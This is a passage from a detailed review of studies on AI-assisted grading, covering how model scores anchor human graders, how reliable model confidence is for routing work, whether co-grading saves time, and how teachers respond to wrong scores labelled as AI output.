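A model's score can bring graders' marks closer together without making them more accurate. Suppose five experts give an essay 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, then see a model's score of 16 and each move halfway toward it. Their marks become 13, 13.5, 14, 14.5 and 15, which halves the spread. Their average error falls from 4 marks to 2 if the essay deserves a 16, but rises from 1.2 marks to 2 if it deserves a 12.

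The experts' average accuracy went up, so the convergence probably did more good than harm in this experiment. To check whether the experts were anchoring on the model's mistakes, researchers could look at only the essays it scored badly and see whether the experts' scores converged there too.

There is some reason to worry about language scores in particular. In *The X-AIssessment Assistant*, Keulemans, Meller and colleagues showed a prototype essay-marking tool built on GPT-4o to seven teaching assistants at KU Leuven in Belgium. Three of them thought it could save time on formal criteria such as language and referencing style, and one said of these criteria, "You can almost blindly accept it." They still preferred to rely on it for form after learning that its scores had agreed less well with human marks on language than on content. The study recorded opinions and did not measure grading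 accuracy, so it can only suggest why experts might converge most on language.

Greater agreement can also make it harder to spot essays that need another look. When two teachers mark an essay independently and end up 5 marks apart, they know to check it again. That gap may be too small to notice if both have already moved toward the model's score.

### Have later studies found the same thing?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment with new novices and experts. In *CoGrader* (2025), a related study, instructors assess project reports with help from a language model and keep the main responsibility for the grade. It does not compare novices and experts on the same essays, so it cannot test the result.

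The closest later evidence on inexperienced graders comes from *Enhancing graduate students' evaluative skills through AI-supported collaborative marking* (Wu, Goh and colleagues, 2026). The study involved master's students at Hubei University in China and 121 research papers that students had written for a course on AI in education. The model, DeepSeek-V3.1, could look up marking criteria, sample papers and other material in a collection of about 110,000 words. One experienced teacher gave the reference scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

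In the main comparison, 24 students marked 60 of the papers. Their marks differed from the teacher's by an average of 3.3 points when they worked alone and 1.2 points when they worked with the model. This effect is in the same direction as the Beijing result, though the model was newer and the pieces of work were much longer.

Unlike the Beijing novices, the Hubei students also seem to have graded more accurately than the model, whose average error was 2.1 points when it had access to the marking material. But that figure covers all 121 papers and the students' figure covers only 60, so the papers may have differed in difficulty. The Hubei students may also have done better because they could question the model and ask it to justify or revise a score, whereas the Beijing graders received a fixed score and explanation.

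The size of the improvement is also uncertain because Wu and colleagues describe the design in two incompatible ways. In one place they write that twelve students marked alone and a different twelve marked with the model. In another they write that the participants did both. If the groups were separate, some of the difference may come from who was in each group, especially with only twelve people in each. If the same students did both, the order matters because they may have known the papers better the second time.

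Another problem is that the reference scores reflect one teacher's judgment. When the teacher re-marked some of the papers two weeks later, the two sets of marks agreed closely (reliability 0.94 out of 1), so the teacher was consistent, but another expert might have marked the papers differently. If the same teacher's views also shaped the material the model used, the model's output would have reflected those preferences, and students who followed it would have moved closer to the reference scores for that reason alone.

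### Do novices keep the gain without the model?

A trainee who marks well only when she can see a model's score has not necessarily learned to mark. This may not matter much if the school always uses the model, but it is a serious problem if the school expects her to catch the model's mistakes, because she must then be able to mark without relying on it.

Seeing a model's scores could make novices better or worse at grading alone. A novice who marks an essay, sees a different score and reads the reasons for it gets the kind of immediate feedback that people learn from. She might find out that she is 3 marks too harsh and remember this the next time she marks alone. But if she gets used to a score arriving after every essay, she may put less effort into her own marking. Wu and colleagues cite research suggesting that heavy dependence on AI weakens people's monitoring of their own judgement.

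The Beijing experiment cannot settle whether novices and experts grade more accurately with a model's scores, because the graders marked the essays unaided before they saw the model's output and did no unaided marking afterward.

Wu and colleagues were more directly interested in learning. They argue that their results suggest students gradually became better at evaluating academic work. But they didn't test students later without the model either. The drop in error from 3.3 points to 1.2 measures how well students marked while they had help, so it doesn't show how much they learned, if anything.

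They also sorted 269 actions from the students' conversations with the model into types, such as asking for an explanation or pointing out a flaw. Second-year and more senior students monitored and questioned the model's output more systematically, while first-year students relied more on trial and error. This compares different students at one point in time, and the senior students already had more experience of research and academic marking, so the difference cannot be credited to practice with the model.

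## Does the model's confidence show graders where to look?

Models make more errors on work they are less sure of, so a confidence score can help graders find some mistakes. But models also make many errors with high confidence, and there is no good evidence that graders mark more accurately when they can see the confidence score.

A school can use the model's confidence in two ways. It can display the confidence level beside the automated score, as Xiao and colleagues did, and hope that graders look harder at essays with low-confidence scores. Or it can use confidence routing, where the system accepts the confident scores and people mark the rest. Displaying confidence only helps if graders respond to it sensibly. Routing doesn't depend on their response, but it requires that the confident scores contain few errors.

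### How a system computes its confidence

Xiao and colleagues' classifier proposes the most probable mark and uses that mark's probability as the confidence score. Prompted language models offer a similar score because they assign a probability to each word they write, including the "yes" or "no" that grades an answer.

These probabilities have a weakness on long scales, because the classifier treats the marks as unrelated categories. Suppose it scores two essays out of 20, and 11 is the most likely mark for both, with a probability of 0.18. For the first essay, nearly all the remaining probability lies between 9 and 13, while for the second it extends from 3 to 18. The confidence is the same, but the first score is probably within two marks of the right one and the second could be off by eight.

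In *Balancing Cost and Quality*, Funayama, Sato and colleagues (2022) tested two alternatives on short exam answers. One was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a mark on a continuous scale and estimates each prediction's variance, which could distinguish those two essays. The other, called a trust score, compares a new answer with answers that people have already marked. The score is high when the new answer is much closer to the most similar answer with the proposed mark than to the most similar answer with any other mark.

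Another approach is to run the model several times on the same work and treat a small spread in scores as high confidence. The scores can differ because language models choose their words partly at random. The method only detects errors that vary between runs.

The simplest method is to have the model rate its own confidence. In the olympiad study, GPT-5.5 attached a confidence label to each question part in the second round of grading. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) combines signals from the model with uncertainty estimated from the dataset.

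### Is 90% confidence right 90% of the time?

If a model is well calibrated, the scores it gives with a confidence of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. To check this, a school needs a sample of work that people have marked without seeing the model's scores. It groups the sample by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of scores that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size:

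$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

$n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $n$ is the total number of answers, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. In a made-up example, a model scores 200 answers. It gives 100 of the scores a confidence of 0.9, and 75 of those are right. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.6, and 55 of those are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.10.

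A low ECE does not guarantee that confidence helps graders find errors. The model in this example is right on 130 of the 200 answers. If it gave every score a confidence of 0.65, its ECE would be 0, but graders could not use the confidence to tell which scores were more likely to be wrong.

AUC measures how well the model's confidence separates right scores from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right score has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means that every right score has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The invented sample has an AUC of 0.61.

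A model's confidence can be a weak guide to which of its grades are wrong. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, had seven open-weight models decide whether answers in three science collections satisfied a rubric item. They compared three measures of confidence: the model's stated confidence, agreement across five runs, and the probability of the word "yes" or "no". Stated confidence had the best calibration, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.166, against 0.229 for repeated runs and 0.235 for word probability. But its AUC, which measures how well it separates correct grades from incorrect ones, was only 0.61 to 0.64 for the larger models and 0.57 to 0.59 for the smaller ones, where 0.5 is chance.

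The researchers conclude that asking a model for its confidence is a practical way to identify reliable grades, but from their figures it appears to be a weak one without further adjustment. They also report the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right grade counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and the average for stated confidence was 0.223. A model that is right 75% of the time and gives every grade a confidence of 0.75 has a Brier score of 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. By the same calculation, using each model's overall accuracy as its confidence in every grade would have given a lower average score than its stated confidence in all three collections, for both small and large models.

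The main problem is overconfidence. About 86% of the stated confidences and word probabilities were above 0.8, although the models' average accuracy was between 70% and 78%. All five runs agreed on 89.5% of answers. Even if every answer on which the runs disagreed had been graded wrong, more than one answer in ten would have received the same wrong grade in all five runs.

Bexte, Horbach and colleagues found in *Scoring with Confidence?* that suitable thresholds vary from one exam question to the next, so a school can't pick a threshold such as 0.8 just because it sounds safe. Using stated confidence, Vasquez Ferrer's larger models could grade 31% of answers in one collection but only 4% in another while keeping errors among the accepted grades below 10%.

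Developers can correct overconfidence with marked examples. CHiL(L)Grader, a grading system built by Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), uses temperature scaling, which adjusts all the model's probabilities with a single fitted number. The system scored 35–65% of short answers automatically across three collections and sent the rest to people. Temperature scaling makes a confidence of 0.9 easier to interpret, but for a yes/no grade it leaves the answers in the same order of confidence, so it cannot improve a grader's choice of which to check first.

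### The low-confidence essays in the Beijing experiment

Xiao and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.2 for switching from the fast part of their system to the slow part. The confidence score was useful. On the Chinese students' essays, the fast part alone had a QWK of 0.74 and the slow part alone had 0.73, but switching between them according to confidence gave 0.76.

The researchers then looked separately at the low-confidence essays among the 50 that the novices and experts had marked. The table shows those results alongside the averages for all 50.

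| | Low-confidence essays | All essays, unaided | All essays, with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.6809 | 0.7117 | 0.7734 |
| Novices | 0.5680 | 0.5256 | 0.6609 |
| Model alone | 0.5478 (slow part) | 0.7302 | – |

Experts and novices were both more accurate than the model on the essays it scored with low confidence, experts by a substantial 0.13 and novices by only 0.02. Xiao and colleagues do not report how many of these essays there were. If there were only ten or so, one badly marked essay could change these figures considerably.

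In the abstract, the researchers go further and claim that the system improved human grading particularly on low-confidence essays. Testing this claim requires marks from before and after graders saw the model's output, but the researchers give only one figure per group for these essays and don't specify which marks it describes. It probably describes the revised marks, because they call both figures lower than average human performance, and the novices' 0.5680 is higher than their unaided average. The novices improved on these essays about as much as they did overall if their QWK was 0.43 before they saw the model's scores, but not at all if it was already 0.57.

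Xiao and colleagues also take the lower QWK as a sign that these essays are hard even for people to grade. That may be true, but the QWK could also be lower because most of these essays were middling and had similar scores.

Graders saw the model's confidence, score and explanation together, so even a clear improvement would not show that the confidence caused it. The five experts rated the confidence 4.8 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.7 for the explanations and 4.6 for the scores, and said it alerted them to harder essays. If one expert changed one rating by a point, the average would move by 0.2, so the order of the three features means little. The ratings also measure how helpful the experts found the confidence, which may differ from its effect on their accuracy.

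An experiment that isolates the effect of showing confidence would give two groups of graders the same scores and explanations but show the confidence to only one group. A search for such grading experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none. *Do Deep Neural Nets Display Human-like Attention in Short Answer Scoring?* (Zeng, 2022) reports the nearest match, a randomised experiment that highlighted the words a scoring model had treated as important. The highlighting could help human graders, but it directed them to parts of an answer rather than to scores they should doubt. Developers are adding confidence labels despite this lack of evidence. For example, a system by Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026) labels each grade as High or Low confidence so that teachers can review selectively.

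In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of AI advice more generally, participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, averaging about 5.9 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.6 otherwise. The high-certainty cases may have been easier, and the comparison does not show what happens when people cannot see the AI's certainty. But if a high-certainty label makes graders surer of themselves, it could also make them less likely to check a wrong score.

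### Routing work by confidence

Funayama and colleagues set out a procedure for routing. First, whoever runs the exam decides how much error is acceptable in the final marks. People then mark a sample of answers that the model did not train on, and the model scores the same sample. The system looks for the confidence threshold that accepts as many automated scores as possible without exceeding the error limit:

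$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau}\,|A_\tau| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Err}(\tau) \le e$$

$A_\tau$ is the set of sample answers with a confidence of at least $\tau$, and $e$ is the acceptable error. $\text{Err}(\tau)$ is the error that remains after people re-mark every answer with a confidence below $\tau$. On the real exam, the school accepts scores with a confidence of at least $\tau^*$ and sends the other answers to people.

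In a hypothetical exam with 1,000 short answers, each answer takes a person one minute to mark, and the model's score is wrong by one mark on 100 of them. Of the model's scores, 500 have a confidence of 0.9 or more, and 10 of these are wrong. Another 300 have a confidence between 0.7 and 0.9, and 30 of these are wrong. The last 200 have a confidence below 0.7, and 60 of these are wrong.

| | Threshold of 0.9 | Threshold of 0.7 |
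|---|---|---|
| Answers the model scores | 500 | 800 |
| Human marking time | 500 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Wrong marks if people make no errors | 10 (1%) | 40 (4%) |
| Wrong marks if people are wrong on 10% | 60 (6%) | 60 (6%) |

If people mark perfectly, the lower threshold saves five hours of marking and adds 30 wrong marks. Funayama and colleagues measure error as the square root of the mean squared error. This error is 0.10 at the higher threshold and 0.20 at the lower one, so a school that limited it to 0.16 would have to reject the lower threshold and do the extra five hours of marking.

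The last row shows how much this depends on the graders' accuracy. Funayama and colleagues assume that trained people make no errors. If people are wrong on 10% of the answers they mark, both thresholds leave 60 wrong marks, so the extra five hours don't reduce errors. The higher threshold sends the middle 300 answers to people, who get 30 wrong, the same number as the model. Routing improves the marks only if people are more accurate than the model on the answers they receive.

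The Beijing figures support sending low-confidence essays to experienced teachers, who did much better than the model on them, but give little reason to send them to novices. This conclusion is tentative because the graders had probably seen the model's scores, and a teacher who is sent an essay might not see them.

Funayama and colleagues tested the procedure on English and Japanese short answers, using existing human marks in place of live graders for the uncertain answers. In most settings the final error was close to the chosen limit, and the three ways of computing confidence did about equally well. Routing also saved more work where human markers agreed. Under the strictest limit, the system could score about twice as many answers automatically on questions with above-average human agreement as on the rest.

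A single school may struggle to match their results, because setting a reliable threshold takes many marked answers. Each development set for the Japanese questions had only 50 answers, so the researchers pooled five sets to get more stable results. If a school checks 50 confident scores, a model that is wrong on 6% of its confident scores still has about a one in twenty chance of showing no errors.

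The error limit also applies to the whole exam, including answers that people marked. At the lower threshold in the example, 4% of all marks are wrong, assuming people mark perfectly. All of these errors are among the 800 answers that only the model scored, so 5% of the model's marks are wrong.

### Errors that come with high confidence

An early exam study shows how a grading system can be consistently wrong. Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk (2024), in *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence*, used exams from 252 engineering students at ETH Zurich. Software transcribed the handwriting, and GPT-4 graded each transcript ten times. The researchers measured confidence by the spread of the ten scores.

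On the first problem, the model's scores accounted for 58% of the variation in the teaching assistants' scores. When the researchers kept only the half of the exams with the smallest spread across the model's ten runs, this rose to about 70%, which they still considered too low for a high-stakes exam. Some of the worst errors remained even under the strictest filter. When the software could not read a student's handwriting, all ten runs used the same faulty transcript and produced similarly low scores.

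GPT-4 is now several generations old, and GPT-5.5 graded scanned handwriting far better in the olympiad study. But comparing repeated runs still cannot reveal an error that all of them share, whether it comes from a bad transcript or a vague rubric.

Kortemeyer and colleagues recommended that people check very low scores regardless of the model's confidence. A later calculus study, *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (2025), made this a rule and sent every item below a chosen score to a person, because earlier AI graders had marked correct work wrong more often than they had marked wrong work correct. That rule would catch many of the thermodynamics failures. It would be less useful in the olympiad study, where GPT-5.5 tended to give too many marks, so a school needs to know whether its model marks too harshly or too generously before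 deciding which scores to recheck.

Commercial products now offer confidence labels too. In *Pensieve Grader*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe their company's system for university science and mathematics courses, which labels each grade as high, medium or low confidence. For each label, instructors can choose whether to see the AI's grade and whether a person must confirm it. Hiding uncertain grades would let instructors mark those answers without being anchored by the AI.

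Yang and colleagues report that high-confidence grades were right 95.4% of the time, ranging from 93.5% in mathematics to 97.5% in chemistry. They do not give the accuracy of medium- and low-confidence grades or the share of answers in each group, so readers cannot tell how well the labels separate right grades from wrong ones. If the system were right on 95% of all answers, an instructor would learn almost nothing from a high-confidence label.

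Their headline claim, that the system cuts grading time by 65% on average, also depends on the labels. It comes from a formula and not from timing instructors with and without the system:

$$t_{\text{with}} = t_{\text{avg}}\,(N - c)$$

$N$ is the number of answers, $t_{\text{avg}}$ is the average time to grade one by hand, and $c$ is the number of high-confidence grades that are right. The formula therefore counts no time for checking the right grades and the full hand-grading time for the wrong ones, as if instructors already knew which were which. Out of 1,000 high-confidence grades, about 46 would be wrong. An instructor who checked 50 at random would find about two of them, and would have to check the other 950 to find the rest.

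The olympiad study shows more clearly how errors divide between confident and doubtful grades. Pathak and colleagues compared GPT-5.5's grades with the examiners' on 1,898 question parts at the selection camp. Of the model's grades, 1,724 (91%) had high confidence and no review flag. Accepting all of these would have let through 87 grades (about 5%) that differed from the official mark by more than one point.

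The study's overall error rates imply roughly 150 differences of that size, so about 60 of them were among the 174 parts the model marked as doubtful. About a third of the doubtful parts therefore had a large error, compared with one in twenty of the confident ones. The labels clearly pointed examiners toward likely errors, but the model was confident about so many more parts that those still contained more than half of the large errors.

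Pathak and colleagues conclude that confidence should help examiners decide what to inspect first, and that an examiner should still make the final decision on every part. This is sensible if examiners keep reading the confident parts carefully. Suppose an examiner without confidence labels would catch 75 of the 150 large errors. With labels, she studies the doubtful parts and catches 54 of their 60 errors, but she skims the confident parts and catches only 17 of their 87. Her total falls to 71, even though a doubtful part was about seven times as likely as a confident one to contain a large error.

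## Do automated scores save graders time?

Little evidence so far suggests that automated scores save time when graders check them properly. In the largest timed trial, teaching assistants took about as long with AI suggestions as without them, although they gave students much fuller feedback. One small study reports that marking time fell by more than 80%, but its six assessors timed themselves, and it gives no accuracy results.

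### Which minutes count

Much of the evidence on time comes from teachers' own reports. *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026) reports a survey in which half of teachers said AI had reduced their workload, but only a third said it had reduced their hours. One in ten said it had added to their workload. The survey covered all uses of AI, not just marking, but it suggests that work can feel lighter without taking less time. Ratings of how efficient a tool feels are therefore a poor substitute for measured time.

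Xiao and colleagues claim that their system made both novices and experts more efficient, but they base this on a rating of 4.4 out of 5. Their experiment could not have measured a time saving, because the graders marked every essay unaided first. If marking an essay takes four minutes and reviewing the model's score takes one, each essay takes five minutes, which is longer than marking it alone. Timing only the review would not help either, since a grader who has just marked an essay can check a score faster than one who has never read it. The evidence on efficiency in *CoGrader* is also a set of ratings. The instructors rated the model's first scores higher for efficiency than for reliability, so they felt the scores sped them up even where they doubted them.

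Reported time savings can also mislead if they leave out work done before or after grading. No More Marking's *An AI marking case study*, by a company that sells assessment software, advertises a fall from four hours to twenty minutes at one English school. Other schools might not save as much, depending on which tasks the twenty minutes include. Handwritten exams have to be scanned first, for example, and No More Marking says that in another of its trials, a school's print room needed a couple of hours to print and scan the papers. Someone may also have to prepare the rubric, and teachers have to answer students who dispute their marks.

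The time saved also depends on how much marking the teacher would have done without the tool. The Straits Times' *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* describes a Singaporean English teacher who uses Markly, a feedback tool from the country's education ministry. He first marked three to five scripts in detail so the tool could copy his style. His students then went through six drafts in three weeks, which he estimates would have taken practically a whole term by hand. But few teachers would mark six drafts by hand, so most of the benefit is probably extra feedback rather than hours saved. He chose not to use the tool's grades.

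### Equal time and fuller feedback in an economics course

The best evidence comes from *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026), a study of a tool called FeedbackWriter in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan in early 2025. The study included 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. Students wrote a first and a final draft for each of two assignments, and the teaching assistants graded 1,366 drafts, 703 of them with AI suggestions.

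The rubrics had about 35 items per essay, such as explaining that both buyers and sellers bear the burden of a tax. For each item, GPT-4o highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the requirement and drafted a comment. Graders could reverse the judgement, and students saw only the comments that graders chose to insert. The tool left the final score blank, but graders used the judgements to work it out. In the comparison condition, graders had the same layout and rubrics, and a bank of comments from earlier semesters, but no AI.

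Lu and colleagues randomly assigned the assistants, along with their class sections, to use the AI on either the first or the second assignment. Each assistant graded one assignment with the AI and one without it, so a naturally slow grader counted in both conditions.

The researchers used the system's logs to measure the time between the first and last recorded action on each essay. They report that grading times were comparable and did not decrease. The measure is rough because a break in the middle of an essay counts as grading time. The trial makes a large saving unlikely, but the findings give no minutes or margin of error, so a reader cannot tell whether it rules out a smaller one, such as two minutes in twenty.

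In interviews, however, the assistants said the suggestions saved time, and one said that feedback would be "much quicker with the AI". If the researchers had relied only on interviews, they would probably have reported a time saving.

The time spent checking the AI is part of the explanation. The assistants said they judged each rubric item themselves before looking at the AI's judgement, and some spent extra time rereading the highlighted passage when the two differed. They kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements and corrected the other 11.3%, but they had to check them all to find the errors. Lu and colleagues list checking the AI and editing comments by hand among the main uses of the assistants' time.

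The assistants also gave more feedback. On first drafts of the first assignment, they left an average of 10.5 comments with the AI and 6.6 without it. On the second assignment, they averaged 15.1 with it and 7.5 without. Across the trial, the average feedback on an essay grew from 157 words to 286. If grading time really was equal, the assistants used any writing time they saved to give more feedback.

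The AI-assisted feedback seems to have helped the students revise. With it, the average draft went from meeting 47% of the rubric to 69%, compared with a rise from 50% to 67% without it. Lu and colleagues report an effect size of d = 0.50, or half a standard deviation. The effect looks smaller in the raw figures, where the extra improvement was about 6 percentage points and improvements had a standard deviation of 16. The statistical model presumably removed some of the variation between students before the researchers calculated d.

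The scoring of the drafts may also have favoured the AI condition, because the researchers used GPT-4o with the same procedure that had produced the suggestions. A human expert who checked 60 essays agreed with about 85% of its judgements, so the scores are reasonable on the whole. But students in the AI condition had received comments based on GPT-4o's reading of the rubric, and their revisions were then scored by GPT-4o. Some of their improvement may come from learning what GPT-4o scores highly. After revising, students also took a test, which people graded without knowing who had received which feedback. Average scores were 59% with the AI and 56% without it, and the difference was not significant once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

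### When the draft comment arrives after the score

In a second trial, reported in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) studied feedback separately from scoring. They worked with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students on a university machine learning course where written comments were optional. Each teaching assistant first scored an answer without help and clicked a button when finished. For a random half of the answers, the teaching assistant then saw a draft comment from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and could use, edit or ignore it. The instructors had asked for scoring to come first because they worried that teaching assistants would rely too much on the AI.

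The drafts increased the share of answers that received a comment by 10.8 percentage points. They also added 10.6 seconds per answer to the feedback stage (95% confidence interval: 2.4 to 18.8 seconds). Over the roughly 1,400 answers that came with a draft, that is about four hours, shared among 11 people over a semester, or about a minute and a half of assistant time for each additional comment.

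That may be worthwhile for a course that wants more feedback. Three course experts compared 105 pairs of comments on answers with equal scores, without knowing which came from the AI condition. They preferred the AI-assisted comment in 65 pairs and the other one in 4. But the drafts did not make commenting quicker. When assistants left a comment, they took about 25 seconds longer if they had seen a draft, although this difference was not statistically significant. One assistant said that proofreading a draft took longer because she had to check that the problem it described was real.

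The experiment started timing only after the assistant had finished scoring, so it cannot show whether a model's score speeds up scoring. For 3.9% of the answers with drafts, or about 55, assistants said after reading the draft that they would have given a lower grade. Changing those grades would take more time, though it might correct some mistakes.

The assistants' habits changed during the semester too. They used the draft in 60% of the comments they wrote on the first homework and 34% on the fourth, a decline that a trial lasting one afternoon would not show. One assistant said that by the end of the semester she had stopped reading the drafts so that she could finish grading.

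Both of these trials involved a lot of writing, which is the part of grading that a language model can most obviously speed up. A grader who only enters a number spends most of her time reading the work, and she still has to read it to check the model's score.

### Six assessors and a much larger saving

*AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment* (Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues, 2026) reports a far bigger effect. At a workshop at an Australian university, six assessors each marked one teaching portfolio alone and then another with a GPT-4 system that found relevant excerpts, suggested scores and drafted feedback. Trainee teachers submit these portfolios of lesson plans, student work and reflections to show they are ready to qualify. The table shows the assessors' times.

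| Assessor | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 10 |
| 2 | 90 | 15 |
| 3 | 32 | 8 |
| 4 | 66 | 12 |
| 5 | 57 | 10 |
| 6 | 175 | 25 |
| Average | 78.8 | 13 |

Every assessor was at least 75% faster with the AI, which is hard to attribute to chance. But the AI may not explain all of the difference. Everyone used it on the second portfolio, which was about teaching mathematics rather than literacy and may have been easier to mark. By then the assessors had also just practised with the rubric and may have been keen to finish. They reported their own times, and the times with AI are approximate. One of the unaided times is 175 minutes, although the session was supposed to last 90. Leaving that assessor out lowers both averages but hardly changes the percentage saved.

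The more serious problem is that the findings include no reference score or other measure of whether the marks were right, although the paper's abstract lists accuracy among the things compared. The findings do include how often the AI's feedback agreed with the assessors' (52% strong agreement and 26% partial), but agreement does not measure accuracy.

The assessors may not have read the second portfolio closely. They normally spend three to four hours on each one. With the AI, they had about 13 minutes to read the portfolio, form their own view, check the AI's excerpts and edit its feedback. Their feedback also grew from roughly 250 words to 600, so the AI must have written most of it. The assessors said they saved time by writing less, not by scrutinizing the evidence less, but the study did not measure scrutiny and so cannot confirm this.

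Ersozlu and colleagues call the study a pilot, say that the differences should not be read as effects of the AI alone, and recommend that later studies use the same portfolios in both conditions.

### Marking in parallel

Checking whether a model marks well takes a school extra time at first. Wensleydale School in Yorkshire tried AI marking on mock GCSE papers in English and history (GCSEs are the exams pupils in England take at about sixteen). The headteacher told the BBC that the trial had increased workload in the short term because teachers were still marking alongside the system (Johnson, *'Our teachers use AI to mark mock exams'*). That increase is little guide to how long marking would take after the trial, and neither that report nor EdExec's *Yorkshire School Trials AI to Mark Exams Amid Workload and Cost Concerns* gives measured times.

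EdExec gives a price of around 45p per extended answer. If a teacher's time costs £30 an hour, 45p pays for 54 seconds. The system would therefore have to save nearly a minute per answer to cover its cost, plus any time teachers spend checking it.

Some of that extra work may have to be permanent. Jisc, a British non-profit that provides technology services to universities and colleges, ran year-long pilots of AI marking tools with staff and students from 38 institutions. FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach* reports that participants identified parallel marking as a way to keep human judgement in marking. But if a teacher also marks every script in full, the model cannot save her any marking time.

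A grader can instead start from the model's output, but this also raised a concern in the pilots. According to Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds*, the organisers worried that academics might just scan the work and the AI's feedback before clicking "next". They did not attribute this to laziness alone, because staff had adopted the tools to reduce their workload and so expected to be able to trust the output.

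### A break-even calculation

Whether co-grading saves time depends on how long it takes to check a score, how often the grader has to correct one, and how long a correction takes. For $n$ essays, the total saving is

$$\text{saving} = n\,(u - c - q\,r) - S$$

Here $u$ is the time to mark an essay unaided, $c$ is the time to check the model's score, $q$ is the share of scores the grader corrects, $r$ is the extra time for each correction, and $S$ is the set-up time. (Confidence routing avoids $c$ for the scores it accepts.)

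In an invented example, a teacher has 100 essays that take 10 minutes each to mark without AI, or 1,000 minutes in total. Setting up an AI grader takes an hour, and its score is right on 66 of the essays. That rate is similar to one in *PyEvalAI* (2025), which describes an AI grader for programming notebooks. Human tutors' scores matched the AI's on 182 of 277 solutions, or 65.7%.

The teacher can check each score carefully in 6 minutes and find all 34 errors, or check it quickly in 2 minutes and find only 10. Each correction takes another 7 minutes, because she has to decide on a new mark and rewrite the comment.

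| | Careful check | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Checking 100 scores | 600 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Correcting the errors she finds | 238 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Total | 898 minutes | 330 minutes |
| Saved, compared with marking alone | 102 minutes | 670 minutes |
| Wrong scores left in place | 0 | 24 |

With the careful check, the teacher saves 4 minutes on each score she accepts but loses 3 on each one she corrects. Over 100 essays, she gains 264 minutes, loses 102 and spends another 60 on set-up, which leaves a net saving of 102 minutes. That saving would disappear if a careful check took just over 7 minutes instead of 6. With a class of 30, she would save only 49 minutes before set-up and end up 11 minutes behind. She would need at least 38 essays to come out ahead.

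A high acceptance rate does not guarantee that graders save time either, especially if the rate counts judgements on parts of an essay. On the first assignment, the Michigan assistants kept nearly nine in ten of the AI's judgements, but each essay had 35, so they still reversed between four and five per essay. On the second assignment, after the instructors had made the rubric more explicit, the assistants reversed fewer than one per essay. Comparing grading times on the two assignments could show how much time fewer corrections save, though the essays also differed.

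The quick check saves more than six times as much time as the careful one. Part of that comes from spending less time on each check, but 168 minutes come from 24 errors the teacher missed, each of which would have taken 7 minutes to correct. A missed error looks the same as a correct score on a timesheet because neither adds correction time.

Appeals would correct only some of the 24 wrong scores. Suppose 12 are too low, all 12 students complain, and each complaint takes 15 minutes to resolve. The quick check still saves 490 minutes after that time is subtracted. The other 12 students' scores are too high, so they have no reason to complain, and the school would find those errors only if someone re-marked a sample of the essays without seeing the model's scores.

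## Do teachers correct a wrong score that carries an AI label?

In the largest experiment on this question, teachers only partly corrected an obviously wrong score, and they corrected it a little less when they believed an AI, rather than a colleague, had given it. The AI label made a clear difference only when the score was too low. When it was too high, they corrected it by a similar amount whichever label it carried.

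Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, report the experiment, in which 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece each marked one short exercise. The researchers tested whether the supposed source of a wrong score affected the teacher's own mark. The experiment is far larger than the Beijing study, which had fifteen graders, but its question is narrower.

### One exercise and a proposed 5 out of 10

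Each teacher saw an exercise with five answers in a subject they taught, such as mathematics or Ancient Greek. A checklist showed whether each answer was right or wrong. Each answer was worth 2 points, so a teacher could find the fair mark by counting the right answers. The exercise came with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, and the teachers then entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

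The researchers randomly varied whether the proposed mark of 5 was too harsh or too lenient, and whether they told teachers it came from a colleague or an AI grading system. In the harsh case, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was three points too low. In the lenient case, only one answer was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was three points too high.

The researchers had chosen the 5 themselves. They designed the exercises with a small focus group that included three educators, and had ChatGPT-4o grade similar work to check that it made mistakes like the ones in the exercises. The results therefore depend on what teachers believed about AI, not on how well any particular model grades.

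Some teachers saw the same score labelled as a colleague's, so the experiment can distinguish deference to a machine from ordinary anchoring, which the Beijing study could not do.

The main outcome is the grading fairness gap, the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair mark:

$$\text{gap}_i = |g_i - f_i|$$

Here $g_i$ is the mark teacher $i$ gave and $f_i$ is the fair mark for the exercise that teacher saw. A teacher who gives a 6 or a 10 to an exercise worth 8 has a gap of 2. A teacher who accepts the 5 has a gap of 3 in both the harsh and the lenient case.

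### Is the effect 22% or 14%?

The table shows the average gap under each label. The adjusted difference comes from a regression that controls for the teachers' counties, subject fields and personal characteristics.

| | Colleague's label | AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) | p |
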